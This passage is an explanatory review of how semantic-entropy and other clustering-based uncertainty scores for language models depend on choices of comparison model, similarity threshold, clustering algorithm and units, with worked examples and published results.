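# How much clustering-based uncertainty scores for language models depend on arbitrary design choices

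## How sampled answers become an uncertainty score

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. An uncertainty score should be high when a model's answer is likely to be unreliable, and one popular family of scores is based on the differences between runs. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. With ten answers, the score is zero if they all have the same meaning and reaches its maximum if all ten meanings are different.

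This kind of sorting is called clustering, which means dividing items into groups without an answer key to check them against. Anyone who clusters answers has to choose the model that compares them, how similar two answers must be to count as the same, the algorithm that forms the groups and the formula that turns the groups into a number. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that such choices change the scores "in ways that lack external justification". The size of these changes matters in practice because the scores could be used to decide which answers a person sees.

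*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, the best-known score in the family, to fix a fault in earlier scores, which measured the spread over exact strings. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Entropy, the standard measure of spread, is 0.94 over the three strings. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which is a fairer picture because most of the variation was in the wording.

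A year later, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published a revised version in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which includes a variant that needs no access to the model's probabilities. They aim to detect confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different answer. They acknowledge that the method does not detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

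### From ten answers to a decision

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers per question at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is; near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely token. They also sample one answer at temperature 0.1 and grade that one as right or wrong. The uncertainty score is computed from the other ten, so it describes the model's behaviour on the question, and those ten may not include the answer a user would read.

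Researchers usually sample ten answers per question. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to twenty and found no significant gain beyond ten, and every extra answer costs money. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) use semantic entropy to decide when a small model should hand a question to a large one. They calculate that, with ten sampled answers for every question and one question in ten handed on, the scheme saves money only if a large-model answer costs more than 11.1 times as much as a small-model answer.

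Next the program uses a comparison model to compare the answers in pairs; ten answers make 45 pairs. Kuhn and colleagues use an entailment model, also called an NLI (natural language inference) model, which classifies whether one text implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other. The program gives the model the question along with the answers, because "Paris" implies "Paris is the capital of France" only when read as a reply to "What is the capital of France?"

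Other developers prompt a general-purpose language model to compare the answers, as Farquhar and colleagues do with GPT-3.5 in their main experiments. Others use a sentence encoder, which turns each answer into a vector (an embedding), and measure the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Because cosine similarity is continuous, this method needs a threshold above which two answers count as the same. All these components make mistakes, with some separating paraphrases and others grouping contradictory answers together.

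An algorithm uses the comparisons to partition the answers into groups, with each answer in exactly one group. The algorithm of Kuhn and colleagues goes through the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if it and that first member imply each other, and otherwise starts a new group. Checking one member per group is enough if sameness of meaning is transitive, so that A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C. The judgments of real comparison models are not guaranteed to be transitive, and when they aren't, the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

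A formula turns the partition into an uncertainty score, which the system compares with a decision cutoff. If the score is above the cutoff, the system withholds the answer or passes the question to a person or a larger model. This cutoff is separate from the similarity threshold, which applies to a pair of answers.

### Semantic entropy in two forms

Call the groups $C_1, \ldots, C_K$ and let $p_k$ be the weight of group $C_k$, with all the weights adding up to 1. Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the weights:

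$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

$H$ is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if all the weight is in one group. With $n$ answers it is at most $\ln n$, which is about 2.30 for ten answers.

Builders define the weights in two ways. In the probability-weighted form, each answer $y_i$ to a question $x$ counts in proportion to the probability that the model gave it:

$$p_k = \frac{\sum_{y_i \in C_k} p(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(y_j \mid x)}$$

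The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers get tiny probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues correct for length by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities instead of summing them, though they concede that this has little theoretical justification. The corrected values can add up to more than one, so the method divides them by their total to make them sum to one.

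The counting form drops the probabilities and uses the share of answers in each group:

$$p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{n}$$

This version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the answers, so it works on commercial models that hide their probabilities. They found that it performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that with only ten answers the score tends to be too low, because the sample misses some of the meanings the model could produce.

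Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, write the whole family in one line:

$$U = F(S)$$

Here $S$ is an $n \times n$ table whose entry $S_{ij}$ records how far answers $i$ and $j$ agree as answers to the question. The function $F$ summarises that table in a single uncertainty score $U$. In the probability-weighted form, $F$ also takes the answers' probabilities as input. For semantic entropy, $F$ partitions the answers and computes the entropy of the partition; some other scores skip the partition and work directly on graded similarities. If two scores differ on the same ten answers, they compute $S$ differently, use a different $F$, or both. One can trace the difference by changing either step while holding the other fixed.

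### One question, three scores

In an invented example, a program asks a model "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" ten times and gets "1989" four times, "9 November 1989" three times, "November 1989" once and "1990" twice. The Wall fell on 9 November 1989, so eight of the ten answers are correct, though they differ in precision.

Strict mutual entailment puts "9 November 1989" and "1989" in different groups, because the first implies the second but "1989" does not imply any particular day. It also separates "November 1989" from both. Comparing only the year puts all eight answers that give 1989 in one group. A loose measure of topical similarity may merge all ten answers, since they are all dates for the same event.

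| Comparison | Group sizes | Semantic entropy (counting form, nats) | Decision at a cutoff of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer implies the other | 4, 3, 1, 2 | 1.28 | withhold |
| Same year | 8, 2 | 0.50 | accept |
| Same topic | 10 | 0 | accept |

The sum for the first row is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.230 + 0.322 = 1.28. The model's behaviour and $F$ are the same in all three rows, and only $S$ changes. If 1 stands for "same" and 0 for "different", the table's 100 entries include 30 ones under the strict rule, 68 under the same-year rule and 100 under the topical rule.

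Which row is right depends partly on how the answer will be used. The year is enough for a quiz, but a chronology of that autumn needs the day, so the strict score reflects a real difference there. The third row is harder to defend because it hides the disagreement between 1989 and 1990, though at this cutoff it leads to the same decision as the second.

Farquhar and colleagues report a nearly identical case. They asked Meta's open model LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The clustering separated the two, so the entropy was high and the method flagged a good answer as a confabulation.

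The same paper contains a rule that would probably have avoided this. For an experiment on biographies, the team switched to an entailment model that missed some true matches. To compensate, they counted two claims as the same if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. With an error-free comparison model, that rule sorts the Berlin answers into groups of 8 and 2. So the first two rows of the table both follow from rules that this paper uses under the name of semantic entropy.

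### Current uses

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), lists four things a system can do when an uncertainty score is high: decline to answer, revise an answer that the supplied documents may not support, ask the user to clarify the question, or review its own reasoning. Pishehvar and colleagues use uncertainty scores to decide when to pass a question from a small model to a large one. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a medical system that samples several sets of diagnoses for one case, groups the equivalent ones, and sends the case for additional review if the entropy exceeds a cutoff.

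These systems use largely different methods under the same name. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) compares answers with a multilingual sentence encoder and a similarity threshold of 0.75, which is based on native speakers' evaluation. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also does without entailment and groups answers by the distances between their embeddings. Pishehvar and colleagues use an entailment model, but they first reduce each answer to a terse final result, which removes much of the variation in wording before the answers are compared. The term "semantic entropy" therefore covers a great many configurations, where a configuration is one full set of choices for the comparison model, threshold, clustering algorithm, formula and sampling settings.

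### Value, ranking and decision

Changing the configuration can change a score's value, the order in which it ranks questions, and the decision based on it. Any one of these can change without the others.

The score's value is the most sensitive to design choices, and it can change even if every answer stays in its group, because builders use different units. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) takes logarithms to base 10, which turns the 1.28 nats of the strict Berlin grouping into 0.56. Pishehvar and colleagues divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers, which for ten answers also gives 0.56. With a cutoff of 0.6, a system would therefore withhold the Berlin answer if it used nats and accept it if it used either of the other units. This is harmless as long as whoever sets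 the cutoff knows the unit, but a cutoff copied from one paper into another system may withhold very different answers there.

As Liang and colleagues point out, nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be. Researchers therefore usually test whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

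Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over exact strings, across 30 combinations of task and model. At 0.790, roughly one pair in five is still in the wrong order. Pishehvar and colleagues reach 0.871 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as Hoche and colleagues note. For example, switching from nats to base 10 has no effect.

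Regrouping the answers, however, can change which question gets the higher score. Suppose the same model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" seven times and "Canberra" three times. Strict entailment and a rule that matches only the fact in question both give groups of 7 and 3 and a score of 0.61. The model's usual answer here is wrong, and its usual answer about the Wall is right. Under strict entailment, the right answer has the higher uncertainty score, 1.28 against 0.61, so the pair counts against the method. If dates match by year, the right answer's score falls to 0.50, below the wrong answer's 0.61, and the pair counts in the method's favour.

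Different methods can rank the same real questions very differently. Chen and colleagues scored questions from the science dataset QASC with three methods and compared the 10% that each method rated most uncertain. For semantic entropy and a score that summarises a graph of similarities without forming groups, the Jaccard similarity (the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.134. Just under a quarter of the questions on one list were therefore also on the other, compared with a tenth for two random lists. Semantic entropy overlapped even less with P(True), which asks the model how probable it is that its answer is true. Their Jaccard similarity was 0.080, meaning they shared about 15% of each list. Whole methods normally differ more than two settings of one method, so these figures do not measure the effect of changing only a threshold.

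The decision depends only on whether the score is above or below the cutoff. In the Berlin case, the drop from 1.28 to 0.50 reverses the decision, and the further drop to 0 does not change it. A good AUROC therefore does not guarantee stable decisions. If a new configuration halved every score, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but every question with a score between one and two times the cutoff would move from withheld to accepted.

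Wienholt and colleagues show that the choice of cutoff can change how many answers are accepted. They asked GPT-4o 706 questions about radiological images, fifteen times each, and accepted an answer if its entropy was at most 0.6 or, more strictly, at most 0.3. They chose these cutoffs because they are about a half and a quarter of the highest possible score. GPT-4o was right on 51.7% of all the questions. The looser cutoff kept 499 questions, with 65.9% correct (the paper reports 62.9%, but its counts for the two separate datasets and the gain it states both give 65.9%). The stricter cutoff kept 334, with 76.3% correct. A clinician would have seen answers to 165 more questions with the looser cutoff, and about 74 of those answers were correct.

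## Choosing the model that compares two answers

The ten Berlin answers scored 1.28, 0.50 or 0 depending on the rule for "same meaning". Most developers never write that rule down. They pick a comparison model and use whatever rule it learned in training, usually for some other task. Even the choice of model can be a matter of habit. CoCoA, an earlier uncertainty score, used a model fine-tuned on human ratings of sentence similarity. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) replaces that model with an entailment model and tests the original only in an appendix.

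### Four kinds of comparison model

An entailment model reads two answers together with the question and gives a probability for each of three labels, entailment, neutral and contradiction. Two answers are equivalent only if each implies the other, so the program runs the model again with the answers swapped. Some scores use only the chosen label and treat two answers as either the same or different, while others use the probability as a graded similarity. The usual choice is a version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, fine-tuned on sentence pairs that people wrote. Comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 runs for ten answers and 380 for twenty. The algorithm of Kuhn and colleagues usually needs far fewer because it does not compare every pair.

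A sentence encoder reads each answer separately, so ten answers need ten runs, and computing the cosine similarities between the resulting embeddings adds almost no compute. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for models that answer questions about images, can compare answers by entailment or by embeddings. According to its formulas, doubling the number of answers quadruples the model runs for entailment but only doubles them for embeddings. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) had already proposed using embeddings. The encoder normally receives the answers without the question.

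Hidden states are the vectors that a language model computes for each token. A program can take the vector at one token, often the last, as a summary of the whole answer and compare answers by the cosine similarity of their vectors. This is the fastest method. Hoche and colleagues timed the comparison of twenty answers at about 0.01 seconds for hidden states, 0.03 for a sentence encoder and 1.1 to 1.2 for an entailment model. But it requires the answering model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide.

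A general-purpose language model can also act as judge. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, give Llama-3-70B-Instruct a few worked examples and ask for a one-word verdict on each pair of answers, in each direction. The examples set how strict the judge is. In one of them, the question is whom Simple Simon met on his way to the fair. One answer names a pie-man, the other a pie-man and three animals, and the example's verdict is that the short answer does not imply the long one. A developer who wanted those two answers in one group would have to write a different example. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, instead give the judge all the texts at once and ask for the smallest set of distinct meanings, which takes one call instead of dozens.

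### Length bias and topic bias

Hoche and colleagues built pairs of answers whose correct verdict was already known, to find out how the models that need less compute fail. All the pairs come from NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions.

In a test of the sentence encoder, sentence-t5-large, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replaced the key fact in a language model's correct answers with a plausible wrong one and left the rest of the wording unchanged. For example, "written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859" became "written by Alfred Wallace and published in 1859". The encoder gave these contradictory pairs a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. It responds mostly to topic and wording, which the two answers in each pair share.

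The test of hidden states used pairs of sampled answers, one right and one wrong, that end in the same four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". Across pairs, the vectors at the last token had a mean similarity of 0.87. The last token's vector reflects the end of the sentence more than the name at the start.

One test of the entailment model paired the shortest and longest correct answers among twenty samples, such as "Charles Darwin." and a full sentence that also gives the date of publication. The entailment probability, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29. Another test compared a full sentence with the bare reference answer ("Paris"). The entailment model's score averaged 0.27 and the sentence encoder's averaged 0.36.

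| Pairs | Ideal similarity | Off-the-shelf model | Encoder trained by Hoche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, different fact (1,000 pairs) | low | sentence encoder: 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Same last four words, different fact (491 pairs) | low | hidden states: 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answer (1,000 pairs) | high | entailment model: 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference (1,000 pairs) | high | entailment model: 0.27; sentence encoder: 0.36 | 0.57 |

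(The main text of the paper gives 1,000 pairs for every test, but the appendix counts 491 for hidden states, because natural samples rarely share an ending in this way.)

Hoche and colleagues attribute the 0.29 to the extra detail in the longer answer, which the short answer doesn't entail. That can explain only part of it, because if the model had reliably detected that the long answer entails the short one, the average over the two directions would have been close to 0.5 or above. The model must often have failed to detect this entailment, probably because a fragment like "Charles Darwin." looks nothing like the complete sentences in its training data. The result for "Paris" also suggests this.

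The sentence encoder gives typical contradictory pairs a cosine similarity of 0.91 and typical equivalent pairs 0.36. Any threshold low enough to join those equivalent pairs would also join the contradictory ones. The 0.91 alone might only reflect the encoder's scale, since encoders differ in what counts as a high cosine, but a difference in scale would not explain why the contradictory pairs score higher than the equivalent ones.

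These stress tests identify types of error but don't show how common they are among ten ordinary samples. Each entailment pair consists of the shortest and longest of twenty answers, and Hoche and colleagues don't report how an entailment model scores on the Darwin and Wallace pairs, where it would probably do well. On ordinary answers, McCabe and colleagues found that groupings by a language model, an entailment model and embeddings agreed about equally well with human ones. The last column of the table also favors the new encoder, because the test pairs come from the same pipeline as its training data.

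Hidden states can fail more completely than the table suggests. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) grouped answers by the hidden states of seven models. For the two Gemma models, the AUROC was identical to three decimals at similarity thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The most likely reason is that all the answers to a question had nearly parallel vectors, so they fell into one group at every threshold.

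Length bias raises the uncertainty score, and topic bias lowers it. Suppose a model names Darwin ten times, five times in two words and five times in a long sentence. A length-biased comparison splits the answers 5 and 5, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, so a system that withholds answers scoring above 0.6 withholds a correct and consistent answer. Now suppose the model names Darwin five times and Wallace five times in identical sentences. A topic-biased comparison merges all ten, which gives a score of 0, so the system accepts what is effectively a random choice between two names. The correct scores are 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. If the point of the score is to catch errors, topic bias is more dangerous because it lets guesses through, whereas length bias leads to unnecessary reviews.

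### An encoder built for the purpose

Hoche and colleagues then trained a sentence encoder to avoid these faults. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a larger model marked each answer right or wrong against the reference. A question was usable if it had at least two right answers and one wrong one, which left 1,720. From each of these they drew triplets: a right answer $a$, another right answer $p$ and a wrong answer $n$. The encoder reads each answer together with the question, and training minimises

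$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(a,n) - s(a,p) + 0.2\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. The loss is zero once the two right answers are closer to each other than the right and the wrong one by at least 0.2. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 the loss is 0.1, so training keeps pushing the wrong answer away. Since the wrong answer has the same topic and often the same wording, the encoder has to pick up on the fact in question.

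The choice of wrong answers used in training strongly affected the results. Hoche and colleagues tested several versions of the encoder with a score that summarises graded similarities directly, and averaged the results over 18 combinations of model and dataset. The untrained encoder reached an AUROC of 0.679. Training only on pairs of right answers lowered it to 0.650, adding answers to unrelated questions raised it to 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. Hiding the question from the encoder reduced this only slightly, to 0.742.

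### Changing only the comparison model

Because $S$ and $F$ are separate, they could use this encoder as the comparison model while keeping each score's formula. They sampled twenty answers per question from six models, three text-only and three able to read images, each on three datasets. The swap raised mean AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726 for semantic entropy and from 0.612 to 0.724 for the counting form. It also cut the comparison step from 1.18 to 0.03 seconds per question.

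Across seven scores and 18 combinations, the swap improved 120 of 126 results. One of the scores, token entropy, uses a single answer and compares nothing, so the encoder is used only to weight each token. Excluding its 18 results, the swap improved 105 of 108. Of the six results that did not improve, three are for token entropy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two facts combined. The other three are for scores that use graded entailment on ADVQA, a set of deliberately hard questions about images. Semantic entropy improved in all 18 combinations, though in one of them by only 0.006, far less than the margin of error.

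Hoche and colleagues conclude from this uniformity that the comparison, not the formula, limits these scores. Their results allow a direct test of that claim. One of the scores, kernel language entropy, uses the same entailment model as semantic entropy but keeps the model's graded probabilities and forms no groups. We can therefore start from ordinary semantic entropy and change either the comparison model or the formula.

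| Dataset | Semantic entropy, entailment model | New comparison model, same summary | Same comparison model, graded summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 | 0.688 |
| OKVQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.697 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.712 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.715 |
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.729 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 | 0.548 |
| Mean | 0.610 | 0.726 | 0.682 |

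On average the claim holds, with a gain of 0.116 from the new comparison and 0.072 from the new summary. But on ADVQA and VizWiz the summary made the larger difference, and on HotpotQA the two are nearly level. The average depends heavily on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, which supply about 70% of the total gain from the new encoder. On the other four datasets its mean gain is 0.05. (The comparison is slightly generous to the graded summary, because Hoche and colleagues used the settings that suited it best and did not tune the new encoder's similarity threshold.)

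The two datasets with the large gains also have very weak baselines. On WebQuestions, semantic entropy with the entailment model averages 0.488, a little worse than guessing. For the small model Phi-3.5-mini it falls to 0.436, which means right answers tended to get higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones. Length bias would produce this if right answers varied more in length than wrong ones. Answers could vary widely in length because Hoche and colleagues deliberately put no limit on their length or form.

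Other researchers get much better results from entailment models on the same questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, Hoche and colleagues report 0.672 for semantic entropy with an entailment model and 0.848 with their encoder. Cao and colleagues report 0.833 for ordinary semantic entropy with the same model series, size and dataset. Cao and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5 instead of 1 and used eight extra answers instead of twenty. Their prompts and grading also differ, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The gap of 0.16 between the two baselines is nearly as large as the gain from the new encoder. Much of that gain probably makes up for losses that shorter or less random answers would have avoided.

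The encoder may also have learned something other than agreement between answers. It was trained using correctness labels, which AUROC also uses. If it picked up general signs of a wrong answer, such as vagueness, it could place wrong answers far apart and right ones close together, and the score would improve without measuring agreement any better. Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder never receives a label as input. They show that it gives two statements that the capital of France is Madrid a similarity of 0.980, and two statements that it is Paris 0.975. This is weak evidence, because each pair consists of almost the same words in a different order, and most encoders would score such pairs highly. A convincing test would need many differently worded versions of the same wrong answer. However, none of the test datasets or test models appeared in training, and an encoder of this size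 is unlikely to have stored the answers to thousands of unseen questions. It probably learned mostly to measure agreement, but Hoche and colleagues have not ruled out that it also learned general signs of wrong answers.

Hoche and colleagues chose baselines that use entailment models, a sentence encoder and hidden states. They also left out the strongest competitor, the language model that Farquhar and colleagues used as a judge in their main experiments. The substitution experiment shows that a purpose-built encoder beats general ones that need little compute when answers vary freely in length, but it is still an open question whether it beats a good judge.

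### When a swap changes little

In other experiments, the choice of model seems to matter little. Nahum and colleagues study ambiguous questions. Their system prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5 for possible readings of a question, groups the readings that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. They tested three language models for the grouping step, using the same readings of 1,660 questions from the AmbigQA dataset. AUROC was 0.715 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.705 with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.698 with Llama-3.2-90B.

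They call this reasonably robust because the 95% confidence intervals, each about ±0.025, overlap substantially. But all three judges worked on the same texts, so a paired comparison could detect a smaller difference than the separate intervals suggest. The experiment also tests whether scores detect ambiguous questions, which a high score is supposed to flag, rather than wrong answers. The grouped texts are themselves complete questions of similar form, so length bias has little opportunity to affect the results.

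Cao and colleagues varied the size of the entailment model, comparing three versions of DeBERTa, from "large" to "xxlarge", on two question sets with seven answering models. The largest change in AUROC was 0.007, on Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-7B. On TriviaQA, AUROC changed by at most 0.001.

Two features of their method help explain this. First, it groups two answers whenever neither contradicts the other, so a short and a long version of the same fact end up together even if the entailment model finds no implication in either direction. This makes length bias, the main fault of these models, mostly harmless. Second, the program turns each group into one option of a multiple-choice question, adds "None of the above", and uses the probability that the answering model gives to the option under test as the score. This score is not an entropy and isn't calculated from group sizes. Grouping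 still matters, since using every sampled answer as its own option lowered AUROC on Natural Questions by 0.055 to 0.111.

Changing the sentence encoder can have just as little effect. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares three common encoders, MPNet, BGE and MiniLM, and finds differences of about 0.002 in its measures of coverage and risk. In that method an answer can belong partly to several groups, so a small change in similarity changes the score only slightly. When Hoche and colleagues used six different encoders in their training recipe, the results ranged only from 0.750 to 0.759. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) compares three simple counts of shared words on three datasets and finds generally the same trends in calibration error.

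In all these cases, the old and new comparison models use much the same standard to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Three sizes of DeBERTa with the same kind of fine-tuning on entailment share a notion of entailment and probably miss the same cases. Three language models following one prompt share its instructions. If such models agree, the score is reproducible within that family, but the test can't detect a mistake that the whole family makes.

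### When a swap changes a lot

Nahum and colleagues also compared different kinds of model on the same AmbigQA texts. The language model reached 0.715, an entailment model 0.699, and embeddings 0.660 with either of two clustering algorithms. This 5.5-point range is more than three times the range among the three language models, and the confidence intervals of the language model and the embeddings do not overlap.

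A language model used as the judge also makes mistakes. In one AmbigQA case about a basketball record, it merged questions about the size of the record with one about who holds it. This reduced six readings to two groups and hid part of the ambiguity that the system was meant to detect.

When Cao and colleagues replaced the entailment model with embeddings, the best embedding settings roughly matched it on TriviaQA but fell short by 0.012 to 0.021 on Natural Questions, even with the best of several similarity thresholds chosen for each answering model. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* reports that embeddings were comparable to entailment, and often better, across 20 combinations of model and dataset, but it also uses a different clustering method. These results do not support a general ranking of the two.

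The length of the answers seems to matter more than the dataset. Tjandra and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to say "I don't know" to questions with high semantic entropy, which they computed with either DeBERTa or Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the comparison model. They scored the trained model by its distance from one that answers everything correctly, so lower is better. When answers were a few words long, the two comparison models led to scores of 0.427 and 0.428. When answers were full sentences, DeBERTa led to 0.411 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.364, while the model without this training scored 0.380. So, at least for sentence-length answers, the training helped with one comparison model and hurt with the other, and the same reversal appeared on datasets that the training had not used.

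For very short or highly structured output, using a comparison model can be worse than not using one. *Anchor and Check* (2026) groups short factual answers by exact match after normalising the text. Switching to a small entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points, and an audit of 200 merged pairs found 8% clearly wrong. The differences between methods changed by at most 0.4 points, so the conclusion about which method was best stayed the same. According to the paper, wrong merges also hurt some scores more than others. Its own method compares answers with a single anchor answer, so a wrong merge matters only if it involves the anchor, while in semantic entropy a wrong merge can change the size of several groups.

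*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports a larger loss. A function call is a line of code that a language model writes to start another program, and two calls are equivalent if they run the same functions with equivalent arguments. Grouping the calls with an entailment model gave an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.75 for exact match, and added hours of computing. The result covers only one model and one set of tasks, but the explanation is convincing: training on English sentences doesn't teach a model which differences between two lines of code matter.

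The amount of paraphrase in the answers may explain these results, which are surprising because semantic entropy was designed to avoid the flaws of exact match. Free-form sentences often express the same meaning in different words, so even a flawed comparison model removes more noise than it adds. When the answers are names, numbers or code, there is little paraphrase to remove, and the comparison model's own errors outweigh the benefit.

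Summaries and translations are a harder case, because they are long and the evidence still favours word overlap. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compared three measures of similarity on these tasks: overlap of words in order (ROUGE-L), an entailment model, and embeddings from an encoder that had led a public ranking. Word overlap did best in every comparison except one, translation graded with BERTScore, where embeddings did equally well. BERTScore itself compares embeddings, which suggests that a comparison model may gain an advantage from resembling the grader. If so, part of a good AUROC or similar figure reflects the similarity between the comparison model and the grader.

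A developer can therefore expect only a small effect on AUROC from switching to a bigger or newer comparison model of the same kind, but should test again when changing the kind of model, the typical length of the answers or the type of output. Two comparison models can differ on many individual questions and still produce nearly the same AUROC.

### The limits of a perfect comparison

Having people group the answers removes the comparison model's errors. Ilia and Aziz (2024) did this in *Variability Need Not Imply Error* for 50 ambiguous questions about short passages, with answers from four sizes of Meta's older OPT models. They compared semantic entropy over the human groups with the share of sampled answers that are adequate replies to the question. This share predicted errors better for every model size, even when a language model judged adequacy and semantic entropy still used the human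 groups.

For example, the question "What is a date?" can be correctly answered with a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. A perfect comparison model puts these answers in three groups, so semantic entropy is high even though all three are good. The 50 questions were chosen for being ambiguous, which is where semantic entropy should do worst, and the adequacy score also benefits from a second opinion on each answer. For questions with a single correct answer, a better comparison model should still help.

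A more accurate comparison model does not help detect confident errors, the wrong answers that a model gives every time. A perfect comparison model would put ten phrasings of such an answer in one group, which gives a low uncertainty score. A length-biased entailment model may split them into several groups and so give a higher score, but only by accident.

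## Setting the similarity threshold

When a comparison model returns a number, a program that groups answers needs a similarity threshold to decide whether two answers belong together. A threshold that is too strict separates paraphrases and makes the uncertainty score too high, while one that is too loose groups contradictory answers together and makes the score too low. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* points out that nobody knows the true groups when the program runs, so it cannot check which of these errors it is making.

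### One question at every threshold

The ten answers about the Berlin Wall contain only four different texts. The table gives invented cosine similarities between them. "1989" is closer to "1990" than to "9 November 1989", which is the kind of mistake that topic bias and length bias produce.

| | "1989" (4 answers) | "November 1989" (1) | "9 November 1989" (3) | "1990" (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
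| "1989" | 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| "November 1989" | 0.82 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| "9 November 1989" | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "1990" | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1 |

The simplest rule links every pair of answers whose similarity is above the threshold and puts two answers in the same group if a chain of links connects them. Lowering the threshold from 1 then produces four partitions.

| Threshold | Group sizes | Semantic entropy (counting form, nats) | Decision at a cutoff of 0.6 |
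|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.93 | 4, 3, 1, 2 | 1.28 | withhold |
| 0.82 to 0.93 | 4, 4, 2 | 1.05 | withhold |
| 0.78 to 0.82 | 8, 2 | 0.50 | accept |
| below 0.78 | 10 | 0 | accept |

The score does not change at all as the threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.83, but the next step, from 0.83 to 0.81, halves it and reverses the decision. Jumps can occur only where the threshold crosses a pairwise similarity, because between two neighbouring similarities every yes or no stays the same. Some crossings have no effect. At 0.74, 0.66 and 0.60 the threshold only adds links between answers that already share a group. Ten answers can have up to 45 different similarities, but under this rule every change merges at least two groups, so the score takes at most ten values however finely one varies the threshold. (Some algorithms compare the average similarity between groups, and then the jumps occur at those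 averages.)

The answers are grouped by year, 8 and 2, only when the threshold falls within a range 0.04 wide. This grouping also depends on a single answer, "November 1989", which links "1989" to "9 November 1989". Without that answer, no threshold would give the right groups, because the comparison model scores "1989" as more similar to "1990" than to "9 November 1989".

The uncertainty score jumps at different thresholds for different questions, so the jumps average out over a large dataset. A curve of AUROC against the threshold can therefore look smooth even when answers to individual questions switch abruptly from withheld to accepted.

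### Three published sweeps

In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi repeatedly merge the two groups whose answers are most similar on average. They stop when the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) exceeds a threshold, so a smaller threshold is stricter. Hoche and colleagues varied the threshold for their purpose-built encoder, using the counting form of semantic entropy and averaging over 18 combinations of model and dataset.

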